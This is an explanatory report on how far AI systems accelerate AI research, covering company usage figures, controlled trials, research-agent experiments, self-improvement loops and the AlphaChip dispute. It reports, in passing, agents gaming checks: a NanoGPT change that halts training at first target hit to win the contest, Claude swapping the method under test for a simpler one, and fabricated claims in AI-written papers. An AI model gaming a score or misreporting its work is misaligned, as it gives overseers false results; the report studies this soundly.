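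To test that kind of judgement, Anthropic searched records of its researchers working with Claude between January and March 2026 and picked out 129 moments when a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction. It showed various Claude models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had proposed the better step. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64%.

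Anthropic chose these moments because the researcher had made a poor choice, which made it easier for the models to do better. When it repeated the test on 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models won only about 20% of the time. At win rates of 64% and 20%, a model would match the researchers overall only if about two thirds of their decisions were poor. The improvement from 51% to 64% is still some evidence that the models' research judgement is getting better, though it is based on a modest number of cases and on Claude's assessment of Claude's own choices.

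### The share of research that Claude leads

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude performs. The index rates each kind of task on Epoch AI's scale of automation levels. *AI is now building AI* (Raj, 2026) describes the scale as running from level 0, where AI has no part in the work, to level 5, where it works with no human involved. At level 3 AI "collaborates", doing large chunks of the work under close human direction. At level 4 it "leads", which means that a person describes the task in general terms and supervises while the AI completes most of it from beginning to end.

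Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, and more than 90% was at level 3 or above. No area that Anthropic measured had reached level 5. Anthropic used its own models to assign the ratings.

Reports give different starting points for the rise in the share of work Claude leads. Raj gives less than 1% in February, while CNA's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026) and Chan and colleagues give 1% in March. These figures can both be right, since they are for consecutive months. Either way, the share rose to 26% within about half a year.

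A level 4 task still takes some of a person's time. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* (2026) that more than 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at Anthropic at any one time in August. An agent here is a copy of an AI model that works through a task by itself, using tools such as a code editor. Nobody could follow 30,000 agents closely, so people can supervise most of this work only by checking results or samples.

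### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI announced on 6 September 2026 that it had built an automated "research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines the term as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities and judge which results to pursue. A system can meet this definition without making research as a whole go faster.

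OpenAI's researchers used coding agents only modestly at the start of 2026. By mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day, at the prices that OpenAI charges customers, and the heaviest tenth were each using more than $7,000 worth. The research organisation ran 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Before June the agents' total had been below the humans'. ("Researcher" here includes people who build infrastructure or manage projects.)

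An agent-day doesn't necessarily achieve as much as a human day. OpenAI used an AI classifier to check how often agents succeeded at tasks researchers gave them, leaving out sessions with an unclear outcome. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but researchers had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. That figure leaves out tasks that failed even though a researcher stepped in.

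Besides writing code, the agents increasingly monitor training runs and solve technical problems. After attendance fell, one team stopped holding sessions to help researchers with their experiments. High-level planning remained a minimal part of what the agents wrote.

Google has described its use of AI in less detail. According to Chan and colleagues, Google says it uses AI in "almost all work that involves writing code or configuration", as well as in technical design and research ideas, though how much varies by task. The statement doesn't include a share of code, so it can't be compared with Anthropic's 80%.

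### Why a share of the work is not a speed

Suppose Claude's 26% of Anthropic's research used to take 26% of the staff's time and now takes none. If everything else takes as long as before, the same people can do about 1.35 times as much research (1/0.74). Automating 90% of the work in this way would make them at most ten times as productive. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law, and it also explains Cunningham's growth spurts.

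As Claude wrote more code at Anthropic, people could not review it fast enough, so review became a new bottleneck. OpenAI expects its researchers to spend a growing share of their time on the tasks that are hardest to automate, and expects computing power to matter more as other bottlenecks disappear. Each active experimenter at OpenAI ran more experiments in August 2026 than in any month since the company began counting in January 2025, but its computing power had also grown a great deal, so the increase can't all be attributed to AI agents.

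An episode that same month suggests how much OpenAI's researchers value computing power. On 7 August the company restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons. Over the following week, the number of chips its researchers used for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on models of that class fell by 59%. The researchers moved chips to other models, which offset about 85% of the drop. If OpenAI had been short of ideas or of people to test them, more of the chips would probably have stood idle.

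AI also changes which work gets done. A reader of Redwood Research's blog objected that measures such as the "fraction of work done by AIs" ignore this. For example, Anthropic reports that in April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that this would have taken a person four years. But Anthropic would be unlikely to assign an engineer to that job for four years, so the fixes were presumably worth less to the company than four years of an engineer's normal work.

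In October 2025 Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, guessed that engineers would become less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of their code, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of code with very little value.

Thomas Kwa of the evaluation organisation METR reached a higher figure from the amount of code. Kwa (2026) assumed that a line of code is as good and as concise as before 2025. Under every economic model he considered, eight times as much code implies that coding agents alone have made Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive. He notes that others at METR disagree.

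The estimated gain in research output depends heavily on what we assume about code quality. Suppose research output rises by a third of 1% for every 1% of additional code. Eight times as much code would then double research output (8^(1/3) = 2). If Claude needs two lines where an engineer used to need one, the useful increase in code is only fourfold, and research output rises to about 1.6 times its earlier level. The eightfold figure therefore makes a substantial gain likely, but it doesn't establish whether research output would be nearer 1.5 or 3 times its earlier level.

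### What staff say about their own speed

Another way to measure uplift is to ask the people who use the AI. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 employees from its research teams. The median respondent estimated that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they would have without AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. This last condition is useful because it excludes jobs like the 800 fixes.

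Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. Many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question, and METR has found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. Respondents who use AI all day also have to imagine how a month without it would have gone.

METR had been much more critical of an earlier staff survey in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. METR (2026) concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, because of its sample size, its coarse questions and the way Anthropic had framed them. METR also objected that Anthropic's argument left out the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before automating all of it.

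Even if the fourfold figure is correct, it does not show how much faster AI itself improves. At the time of Mythos Preview, Anthropic estimated that doubling the overall pace of progress would take an uplift of about 40-fold, roughly ten times what it had observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls this estimate very hard to believe and guesses that making research staff work five times as fast would be enough.

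Anthropic and Redwood disagree about how much of research depends on labour. If progress rises with a fixed power of uplift, Anthropic's estimate implies that a fourfold uplift makes progress about 1.3 times as fast, and Redwood's implies about 1.8 times. Neither estimate is based on direct measurement. Redwood's seems more accurate, because a company whose researchers worked 40 times as fast could surely design better experiments and waste fewer of them, even with the same chips.

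### Whether AI progress has sped up

If AI is already speeding up AI research, models should be improving faster than before. A popular test of this is METR's time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Understanding AI explains that METR hired programmers and timed them on the tasks. Speeding up a program that tests trading strategies, for example, takes a person about eight hours.

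Anthropic says that time horizons used to double every seven months and now double about every four. By its account, Claude Opus 3 managed tasks of about four minutes in March 2024, Claude 3.7 Sonnet managed an hour and a half a year later, and Claude Opus 4.6 managed 12 hours a year after that. That is about 4.5 doublings in the first year and three in the second. Three models are too few to establish a trend, but these examples don't show progress accelerating as Claude took over the coding.

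METR then found that Mythos Preview could complete tasks of "at least" 16 hours, which was at the upper end of what METR could measure without new tasks. To find a model's time horizon, the task length at which it fails half of the time, METR needs enough tasks that the model fails, and few of its tasks are long enough for that. If horizons began to double every month, METR could not detect the change with its present tasks.

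The Epoch Capabilities Index covers more kinds of ability. Epoch AI reports that the best score began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, and that METR's time horizons began to grow 40% faster that October. AI-written code can't have been the main cause, since Claude was still writing only a few per cent of Anthropic's merged code. Epoch notes that the speed-up roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, and with more use of reinforcement learning.

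Progress appeared to accelerate a second time in April 2026, with Mythos Preview. Anthropic tracks its own models on a version of the index, and its estimate of the change depended heavily on when it assumed the faster trend began. Growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year if the trend began with Claude Opus 4.5, and from 15.7 to 67.4 if it began with Claude Opus 4.6. The second estimate relies almost entirely on one new model, and a single good model can make a trend look steep temporarily. According to the notes *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Anthropic credited the rise to advances by human researchers, and most of the available tests were too easy for Mythos Preview, which makes its score less certain.

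OpenAI has proposed measuring models by how well they predict text that it kept out of their training, which doesn't require a supply of harder tests. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reports each model's log-perplexity on such text. Log-perplexity is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to each word or part of a word that came next, so lower is better. It was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and below 0.8 for OpenAI's latest models. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability given to the correct next word or part of a word rose from 37% to 40% and then to more than 45%.

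The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that perplexity barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, then improved quickly from GPT-5.3 onwards. Growth in the capability index sped up during those three years. Perplexity did not reflect this because it covers only a model's initial training on text, not what reinforcement learning adds afterwards. The recent improvement looks like a real acceleration in initial training, though Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. OpenAI acknowledges that it tested the models on only a small amount of text.

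The best evidence that AI itself is now speeding up progress comes from METR's investigation inside Anthropic in autumn 2026, whose main results Mowshowitz relays in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR estimates that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with an uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3 times. It thinks AI doing AI research probably accounts for most of this speedup. The comparison period begins just before the acceleration that Epoch dates to April 2024, so reasoning models alone don't explain the recent speedup.

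Outsiders had missed some of this because Anthropic uses unreleased models. Mowshowitz argues that someone looking only at public models could see a jump at Mythos Preview and otherwise a steady pace. Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a report published with the model in September. According to Mowshowitz, a system card for one of Anthropic's smaller Haiku models gave a figure of about 1.7 times, and the estimate rises to about 1.9 when the latest internal models are included. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

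METR's twofold figure includes speedup from all causes. If AI accounted for just over half of the increase, AI alone would have made progress about 1.5 times as fast, or about 1.15 times as fast at the bottom of METR's range. Ajeya Cotra of METR nevertheless thinks the report shows that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold its own safety policy sets for "dramatic acceleration".

METR also found no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. But Anthropic removed the bottleneck analysis from the published version, along with some of the findings that most influenced METR's conclusions about risk, so outsiders can't check how strong that evidence is.

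At twice the earlier pace, two years of progress take one year, which is far slower than an intelligence explosion in Chan's sense. A single doubling could also be a one-time gain from having AI write the code. METR's comparison covers only about a year of faster progress, too little to show whether the pace is still rising.

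## Controlled tests of AI doing AI research

Company figures show how much work AI does, but not how much the same researchers would have done without it. Controlled tests provide that comparison. Organisers can choose at random who may use AI, give people and AI the same problem, or ask outside experts to judge the results. These tests are much smaller than the work inside AI companies, and newer models have often come out by the time the results are published.

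### Developers with and without AI

In the best-known trial, tasks took 19% longer when developers were allowed to use AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39% (METR, 2026). In early 2025, METR recruited 16 experienced developers, who listed 246 tasks on their own open-source projects. METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI.

That result is now mostly of historical interest. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who submitted more than 800 tasks. The original developers took 18% less time with AI, which means they worked about 1.2 times as fast, and the new ones took 4% less. The confidence intervals run from 38% less time to 9% more for the original developers, and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones, so neither result rules out the possibility that AI had no effect.

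METR considers these numbers unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Among those it surveyed, 30–50% had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer avoided submitting anything that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it, and another finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. Some did other work while an agent was running, so they struggled to say how long a task had taken. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged people from taking part.

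These problems most likely hide part of AI's benefit. METR believes developers gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, but it calls its data very weak evidence for the size of the change. A forum reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), tries to correct for the missing tasks and developers, and estimates a speed-up of about 20% using assumptions deliberately chosen to favor a high estimate. The fourfold uplift that Anthropic's staff reported is for a later model and people who use AI all day, so the two figures don't necessarily conflict.

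METR is considering shorter and better-paid trials, and trials in which each developer uses AI either for every task or for none. The second design would stop people from holding back tasks, but it would make recruiting heavy users of AI even harder. A trial inside an AI company would presumably also have trouble recruiting, since researchers there rely on AI more than almost anyone.

### Speeding up the training of a small model

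METR (2026) tested AI working alone on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Contestants must train it on a fixed set of eight chips until it reaches a fixed accuracy in predicting text. They cut the training time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes in April 2026.

To compare AI with people, METR first estimated what it costs people to make progress. Two leading contestants recalled spending about 140 hours on six improvements, which sped up training by 9.8% in total. From this and other evidence, METR estimated that a 1% improvement takes 16 hours of labour, which costs about $2,500. It then gave each of six AI models up to $10,000, including the cost of chips, and five days to improve on the record from March 2026.

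METR summarises each result as an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which AI and people would make equal progress. AI achieves more than people on smaller budgets and less on larger ones. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had horizons of zero, because their apparent gains disappeared when METR repeated the measurements. The two highest horizons were $2,300 for GPT-5.5 and $3,300 for Claude Opus 4.8. By the end of its run, Opus 4.8 had made training about 1.5% faster. At METR's price, people would have made it about 4% faster with $10,000.

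The contest's maintainer would accept about 70% of the two models' ideas, but those accounted for only 50–60% of the speedup. The maintainer's favourite was GPT-5.5's reorganisation of how the program loads its data. Most of the other changes were "fiddling with knobs" and would be less useful for training other models. One rejected change stopped training the first time the model reached the target accuracy, which wins the contest without improving training.

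The horizons depend heavily on how much people are assumed to spend to achieve a 1% improvement. If they spend $1,000, the horizon of Opus 4.8 falls to $120, and if they spend $10,000, it rises to $14,400. METR thinks its own estimate of this cost is probably too low, since it leaves out the published research behind some ideas and the time contestants spent discussing them. The agents also ran many wasteful experiments, which made up 70–90% of the cost of most runs. METR expects a less wasteful setup to save money but not to find many more improvements. As The Decoder notes, the study leaves out Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, which may do better.

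Human contestants in this contest needed about the same amount of labour for each 1% improvement as training time fell from three minutes to one and a half. In the Jones model, this would put β, which measures how fast ideas get harder to find, close to zero. This is the most favourable evidence so far for a software loop, but it rests on contestants' memories and an AI's guesses of how long each contribution took. METR doubts that the pattern would hold over a wider range.

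### Research questions without a score

Training time is easy to measure, but much research has no comparable measure of success. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) therefore gave Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers. One was how to control the persona a language model adopts, and the other was how to detect when the data in a table have shifted from what an AI model expects.

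Each run had six days, $3,000 worth of AI use, chips for experiments and access to the web. The answers weren't online, because the researchers hadn't published them yet. The researchers then graded the AI's papers from 1 to 6, as if reviewing for a leading conference. The persona paper got a 2 and the table paper got a 1.

The agents read the literature, repaired broken machines and ran hundreds of experiments. They handled all the engineering except one software bug, which people had to fix. Nine of eleven collaborators had expected worse, predicting that the agents would get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve.

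The agents' first ideas also resembled the researchers' own. But the agents tested these ideas on small or artificial datasets, dropped them within hours and wrote up the failures. In the persona run, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The agents' own AI reviewer rejected every draft, often for reasons the human graders later gave too. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and never started again with a different approach. Both runs ended with more than half the AI budget unspent.

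Two papers are a small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the submissions, and they had already answered the questions in their own way, spending months on their papers and using far more computing power. Some of the team have publicly doubted that runaway self-improvement is imminent, and they disclose this as a possible bias. Still, neither paper was a borderline case. A second attempt at the table question used GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own software and spent its $3,000 in just over two days. It failed in much the same way, so the original software is unlikely to be the main cause of the failure. Kirgis and colleagues couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model, Fable 5, because the company had limited its abilities in AI research.

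These failures matter less if AI companies improve their models mainly by raising measurable scores. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of the work at leading companies depends on the kind of open-ended research they tested.

Agents have done better on a research problem that can be scored. In an experiment by Wen and colleagues (2026), which Kirgis and colleagues summarise, agents worked in parallel on ways to train a strong AI model using only a weaker model's supervision. The problem is a stand-in for people supervising AI more capable than they are. The agents were scored on the strong model's performance after training, and they beat the human baseline, although that comparison was limited.

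### AI-written papers under review

Other teams have sent AI-written papers to ordinary reviewers. AI Scientist-v2, an automated pipeline from the company Sakana, produces ideas, runs experiments and writes up the results. In 2025, its developers entered three papers in a workshop at ICLR, a major machine-learning conference, where the reviewers did not know who had written them. One paper scored above the acceptance threshold, and the developers withdrew it, as they had agreed in advance. Chan and colleagues call this an early proof of concept.

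Passing peer review is weak evidence of a paper's quality, even when people wrote the paper. Kirgis and colleagues report that when NeurIPS, another leading conference, had two committees judge the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of them. A second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. AI can also produce papers so cheaply that a developer could submit dozens and mention only the successes. The workshop result is more informative than such a selective report because we know that one paper in three succeeded.

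Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, also reported their failures. They built a chain of six AI agents that took a project from an idea to a paper outline, with Claude writing the code and the text. Three of four projects failed while the agents were running or evaluating experiments. The fourth produced a paper on why a method for detecting attacks on AI models doesn't work. A conference for AI authors, which accepted 48 of 254 submissions, accepted the paper after reviews by three AI systems and one person.

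The failed projects often drifted from the original plan. In one, a training program reached 1% of its steps before hitting a time limit. Claude treated the delay as a fault and replaced the method under test with a simpler, more familiar one, so the experiment no longer tested the idea. Trehan and Chopra used models from 2025 and had no human comparison group. People also chose the final four ideas, stopped most of the failed experiments and helped edit the paper.

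*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) found similar problems in a larger sample of 800 attempts at 100 research tasks, and sorts the failures into 45 patterns. The main patterns occurred in all eight systems tested, but rates of fabrication varied a lot between systems, so fabrication, at least, may be fixable. According to the overview *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), only 10 of 37 papers by autonomous systems passed an automated review in one study, and human reviewers found fabricated or unsupported claims in accepted work. The overview also reports that teams of agents did worse than their best member, which is relevant to Trammell's question about how many AI researchers can usefully work in parallel.

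### Loops with more than one round

A test of a single project can't show whether improvements build on one another. AlphaEvolve, which Google announced in 2025, comes closer to showing this. A Gemini model writes variations of a program, a computer scores each one, and the best become the starting point for more variations. A person has to decide in advance how the programs are scored.

*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) cites two of Google's results. AlphaEvolve made a key routine in the training of Gemini 23% faster, and it found a better way to schedule jobs that recovered 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing power. AlphaEvolve thus helped train the family of models it runs on. Training as a whole sped up by much less than 23%. If the routine took a tenth of the training time, for example, the whole run would become about 2% shorter. AlphaEvolve's candidate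 programs changed from round to round, but the scoring rule and the model writing the programs stayed the same. Google's figures are totals, so they don't show whether later rounds brought smaller gains.

In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy ran a simpler loop called autoresearch. An agent repeatedly edited the training code of a small language model, trained the model for about five minutes and checked the result. In about two days it tried some 700 changes and found about 20 that together cut the training time needed to match GPT-2 by about 11%. Karpathy had missed these improvements, though he said they weren't groundbreaking research. The agent changed only the small model's training code, so it did not get better at research itself.

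The Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang and colleagues, 2026) keeps a branching archive of coding agents that modify their own code. It tests each new agent on two sets of programming problems and uses the scores to decide which to keep. An agent can acquire better tools or methods this way, but it changes only the code around a language model, and parts of the search process stay fixed. AIDE2, from the company Weco (2026), changes the tools and instructions of an automated experimenter. It tests each change on separate benchmarks, so a trick that works on only one test is less likely to be kept.

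Self-modification can also fail. After some poor early runs, Kirgis and colleagues asked Claude Fable 5 to improve the software around their research agent. It made sweeping changes based on a single example and swapped one rule for another, without fixing the main problems.

*AlphaLab* (2026) reports how gains changed over time as agents ran experiments on three problems: speeding up programs for graphics chips, training a language model and forecasting traffic. Results improved rapidly in the first 10–15 experiments and levelled off by 25–30, when the best result was typically within 5% of its final value.

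Progress can appear to plateau because runs stop early. In *Program Distillation* (2026), models achieved 73–97% of their gains in the first quarter of their budgeted attempts, but some runs stopped long before the budget ran out. Models achieved only 10–65% of their gains in the first quarter of the attempts they actually made.

*AppSci-Bench* (2026) studies models that build AI agents and then try to improve them. Across seven tasks, it found no statistically significant difference between agents built with and without rounds of improvement. The study had only three builds for each combination, so it could easily have missed a modest gain. The models also soon reached near-perfect scores on tests they had written themselves, after which those tests could no longer distinguish better agents from worse ones.

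### The apple-picking model

Cunningham and Shetty offer an explanation for early gains followed by a plateau. They compare possible improvements to apples on a tree. AI is like a cheap, fast robot that can reach only the lower branches, whereas people are slow but can eventually reach every apple. The share of apples left on the tree is:

h·e^(−a·x − b·y) + (1−h)·e^(−b·y)

h is the share of apples within the robot's reach, x is spending on AI and y is spending on people. The constants a and b measure how fast AI and people, respectively, find apples for a given amount of money. The first term covers the low apples, which both can pick, and the second covers the high ones, which only people can pick.

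Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI can reach 30% of the apples and finds them ten times as fast as people do (a is 1 and b is 0.1 for every $1,000).

| Spending | Apples picked by AI alone | Apples picked by people alone |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 19% | 10% |
| $2,000 | 26% | 18% |
| $5,000 | 30% | 39% |
| $10,000 | 30% | 63% |

People overtake AI at about $3,400 of spending, the expenditure horizon in this example. But a laboratory should switch to people much earlier, after spending about $1,350 on AI, because by then the next dollar gets more done if spent on people. Running the AI again doesn't help much. It picks 19% of the apples with the first $1,000 and only 7% with the second. This is why an agent can match a person's first week of work while two agents fall far short of two people.

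The model fits several of the results. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* reports that agents from 2024 and 2025 did better than experts on AI research tasks when time was short, and worse when it was long. In the NanoGPT contest, people had beaten the agents' final scores by July 2026, so the agents had not run out of improvements to find. The fit is imperfect, though, because the newer AI models in METR's test kept improving slowly as they spent thousands of dollars. Each doubling of spending brought roughly the same gain, which is a gentler slowdown than the plateau in the model.

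A better AI model can find improvements that earlier models couldn't, so each new generation should bring a burst of gains. Overall progress could still look smooth, since companies release models often and people's discoveries create new small improvements for AI to find. The basic model leaves out this effect of people's discoveries. Cunningham and Shetty roughly estimate that in March 2026, agents could advance a well-studied problem by about a week of a professional's work before getting stuck. Elsewhere, they estimate about a month.

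In a second version of the model, the robot grows taller by eating the apples it picks. It can keep growing without human help if each extra centimetre of reach gives it enough new apples to grow by more than another centimetre. The outcome therefore depends on how many improvements lie just beyond AI's present reach, which nobody has counted.

### Why cheap scoring matters

AI did best in these tests when a computer could score an attempt within minutes, and worst when an expert had to read a paper. AlphaLab's agents also progressed fastest on programs for graphics chips, where every experiment gave a clear measurement, and more slowly on training language models, where the measurements were noisier. However, problems that a computer can score quickly also tend to be narrower and need shorter projects, so the scoring may not be the only cause of the difference.

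Evaluations that are easy to run can exaggerate what AI has achieved. METR's *Notes* report that maintainers of software projects would reject about half of the AI-written fixes that pass a popular benchmark's automatic tests. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* describes another experiment, in which reviewers judged a language model's research ideas more novel than those of researchers, but that advantage disappeared when experts carried out the ideas.

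AI reviewers might eventually score open-ended research cheaply, and those scores could then guide training. In Kirgis and colleagues' experiment, the agents' own reviewer correctly accepted none of the drafts, but it was given only bad papers, so it might have rejected good ones too. One of the outside AI reviewing tools recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave its reviews too much weight.

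Scoring some of the most important work would still be expensive. METR notes that the effect of a new training method on a leading model may be unclear until a company has spent millions of dollars on training. Improvements to a finished model, or to the way people use it, are often much cheaper to check, so agents may make faster progress on them.

### Testing a full generation

None of these experiments had an AI model build its successor and then had that successor build its own. An experiment would have to do this to measure how much a gain in one generation's capabilities adds to the next generation's, which is the central quantity in Cunningham and colleagues' theory.

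To test whether AI development accelerates when each model develops the next, a laboratory would need at least three successive models. The first would develop the second, and the second would develop the third, with the same number of people, the same chips and the same budget. Development would be accelerating if the second round took less time to achieve the same proportional gain in efficiency.

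In the second round, the model might be a better researcher, but it would also start from a design with fewer easy improvements left. To separate these effects, the laboratory could give both models the design that the first one started from and compare how far they got. Adding a third team, made up of people working without AI or with an older model, would show how much of the progress depended on AI.

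The laboratory would also need difficult tests that neither model had seen or could use as a target. It would have to repeat each round several times, because one lucky discovery could make a generation look unusually good. Training a leading model can take three months or more, so even running two rounds once could take over half a year. Small models would make the test affordable, but some algorithms help only at large scale, so the result might not carry over to larger models.

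Companies could provide a rougher answer using the generations of AI systems they are already building. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how fast their algorithms are becoming more efficient and what share of their technical advances AI produces. With both figures for several successive generations, outsiders could check whether progress speeds up as AI's share grows, though they would have to allow for the extra chips and staff that each generation gets.

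## AI systems that design chips and robots

An AI agent can run a new program as soon as it has written it, but someone has to build a new chip or robot before it can be used. The hardware side of the cycle therefore has delays that the tests of AI research did not have. AI can now do parts of the design work in hours or even seconds, but how much this shortens a full round of the cycle depends on how long the other steps take.

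### From architecture to working chip

Engineers first plan a chip's architecture, which sets out what the chip should compute, which parts it needs and how data will move between them. They then write the logic in a language such as Verilog, which looks like program code but describes circuits that all operate at once. They simulate this logic to find bugs, a step called verification. Synthesis software turns the logic into a list of connected gates, and layout gives each gate and wire a position on the silicon. Engineers send the finished layout file to a factory, a step called tape-out, and test the chip after it is made.

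| Step | AI's part by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Architecture | Agents compare versions of simple processors, but people choose the overall design |
| Logic | Agents write complete small processors |
| Verification | Agents write tests and fix bugs, using reference programs that people built |
| Synthesis and layout | AI positions large blocks, and agents operate the conventional tools that do the rest |
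| Manufacture | Design agents have no part in it |
| Testing the finished chip | People do it with specialised machines |

Verification is usually the most expensive part of designing a chip. *Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) cites estimates that it takes over half of all spending on a new chip. A single tape-out can cost tens of millions of dollars, so a company can't release a faulty chip and correct it a week later, as it might with software.

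### AlphaChip's layout game

The best-known AI system for chip design, Google's AlphaChip, does the part of layout that positions macros, which are large blocks such as memories. A chip may have hundreds of macros, and a bad arrangement makes the wires between them long and crowded, which slows the chip and wastes power.

Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* compares the task to the board games that AlphaZero learned. AlphaChip starts with an empty grid and places one block at a time. When it has placed them all, a conventional program fills in the smaller components, and AlphaChip receives a reward for the finished layout:

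reward = −(wirelength + ½ density + ½ congestion)

AlphaChip learns from a quick estimate of each layout's quality, based partly on density and congestion. Density is how tightly the components are packed, and congestion is how many wires must share the same space. Measuring a layout's actual speed and power requires industrial software that takes too long to run after every practice layout.

Learning is slow when the whole reward comes at the end, because it is hard to identify which of a hundred placements was bad. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) also points out that good placement depends on factors such as power delivery, which AlphaChip's formula leaves out. It favours learning the reward from experts' layouts instead.

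AlphaChip learns slowly from scratch, so it is first trained on older designs. *That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024) describes a test of this on Ariane, an open-source processor. A version already trained on other blocks produced a layout in 6 hours, while a version without that earlier training took 48 hours to produce one nearly as good.

*A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues, *Nature*, 2021) reported that its method took less than six hours to produce chip layouts as good as or better than people's in power, performance and area. Google says people need weeks or months for the same work.

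### The dispute over AlphaChip

Researchers at the University of California, San Diego, spent about a year trying to reproduce this result, using the part of the code that Google had released. In 2023 they reported that an older method did better. Patrick Madden, who also works on placement, told Communications of the ACM that their attempt was "a sincere best effort".

The older method, simulated annealing, dates from 1983. It repeatedly moves or swaps blocks at random and keeps the changes that help. Early on, it also accepts some harmful changes to avoid getting stuck with a mediocre layout. An internal Google study had likewise found that simulated annealing beat AlphaChip. Google fired Satrajit Chatterjee, who co-wrote the study, in 2022 when he first tried to publish it. According to Goldie and colleagues, a committee at Google had decided that the study's data did not support its claims.

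In 2024, Goldie and colleagues objected that the San Diego group had given AlphaChip no practice on other blocks, a twentieth as many processes for collecting experience, and half as many graphics chips. They also said the group had stopped training too early and used test designs for outdated manufacturing processes. These objections are serious because practice on earlier designs is supposed to be AlphaChip's main advantage.

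*Nature* investigated the paper and in 2024 published an addendum without retracting it. Data Center Dynamics' *Google DeepMind publishes paper refuting criticism of AI chip design platform AlphaChip* reports that an outside expert who had reviewed the paper retracted his favourable commentary on it. The engineer Igor Markov, another critic, maintained that nobody had addressed the major concerns.

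Several people in this dispute have a stake in it. Markov worked for Synopsys, which sells competing software, and had co-written one of the studies he cited against AlphaChip. Andrew Kahng, a senior member of the San Diego group, helped create one of the rival placement programs. Goldie and Mirhoseini now run a company that builds on AlphaChip.

The San Diego group then repeated its tests to address Google's objections. For the current version of *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023) started from the pre-trained AlphaChip model that Google released in August 2024. They used about ten times as many processes to collect training data as before, trained for twice as long as Google suggests and added chip designs for a 7-nanometre manufacturing technology.

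AlphaChip still did not outperform the other methods overall. The group tested three designs in three manufacturing technologies, for nine cases in total. Simulated annealing had the best layout in six cases by AlphaChip's own scoring formula, and AlphaChip had the best in the other three. Simulated annealing also produced shorter wires than the practised AlphaChip in seven cases, though AlphaChip did better in six on a measure of how far signals missed their deadlines. Human experts beat AlphaChip in five of the six cases with large designs.

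The new tests also supported Google on one point, the value of practice on other designs. On a design with 532 blocks, AlphaChip learned nothing useful from scratch but succeeded after such practice.

A more basic problem is that the score AlphaChip is trained to improve may not measure the quality of the finished layout. Cheng and colleagues ranked 30 good layouts of one processor by this score and by their results after full layout. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, the rankings agreed at 0.40 for wire length and only 0.05 for the worst timing delay. Agreement might be stronger in a sample that included bad layouts, but the score is a poor guide for choosing among good ones, which AlphaChip has to do at the end of its training.

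Google's best evidence for AlphaChip is that it uses the layouts in its own AI chips. Goldie and colleagues report that AlphaChip supplied 10 layouts for the TPU v5e in August 2020, 15 for the v5p in September 2021 and 25 for Trillium in October 2022, and that it beat Google's engineers by a wider margin each time. In a blind internal comparison in 2020, AlphaChip also beat one commercial program 13 to 4, with 3 ties, and another 15 to 1, with 4 ties. Google cannot publish the details under its licence terms.

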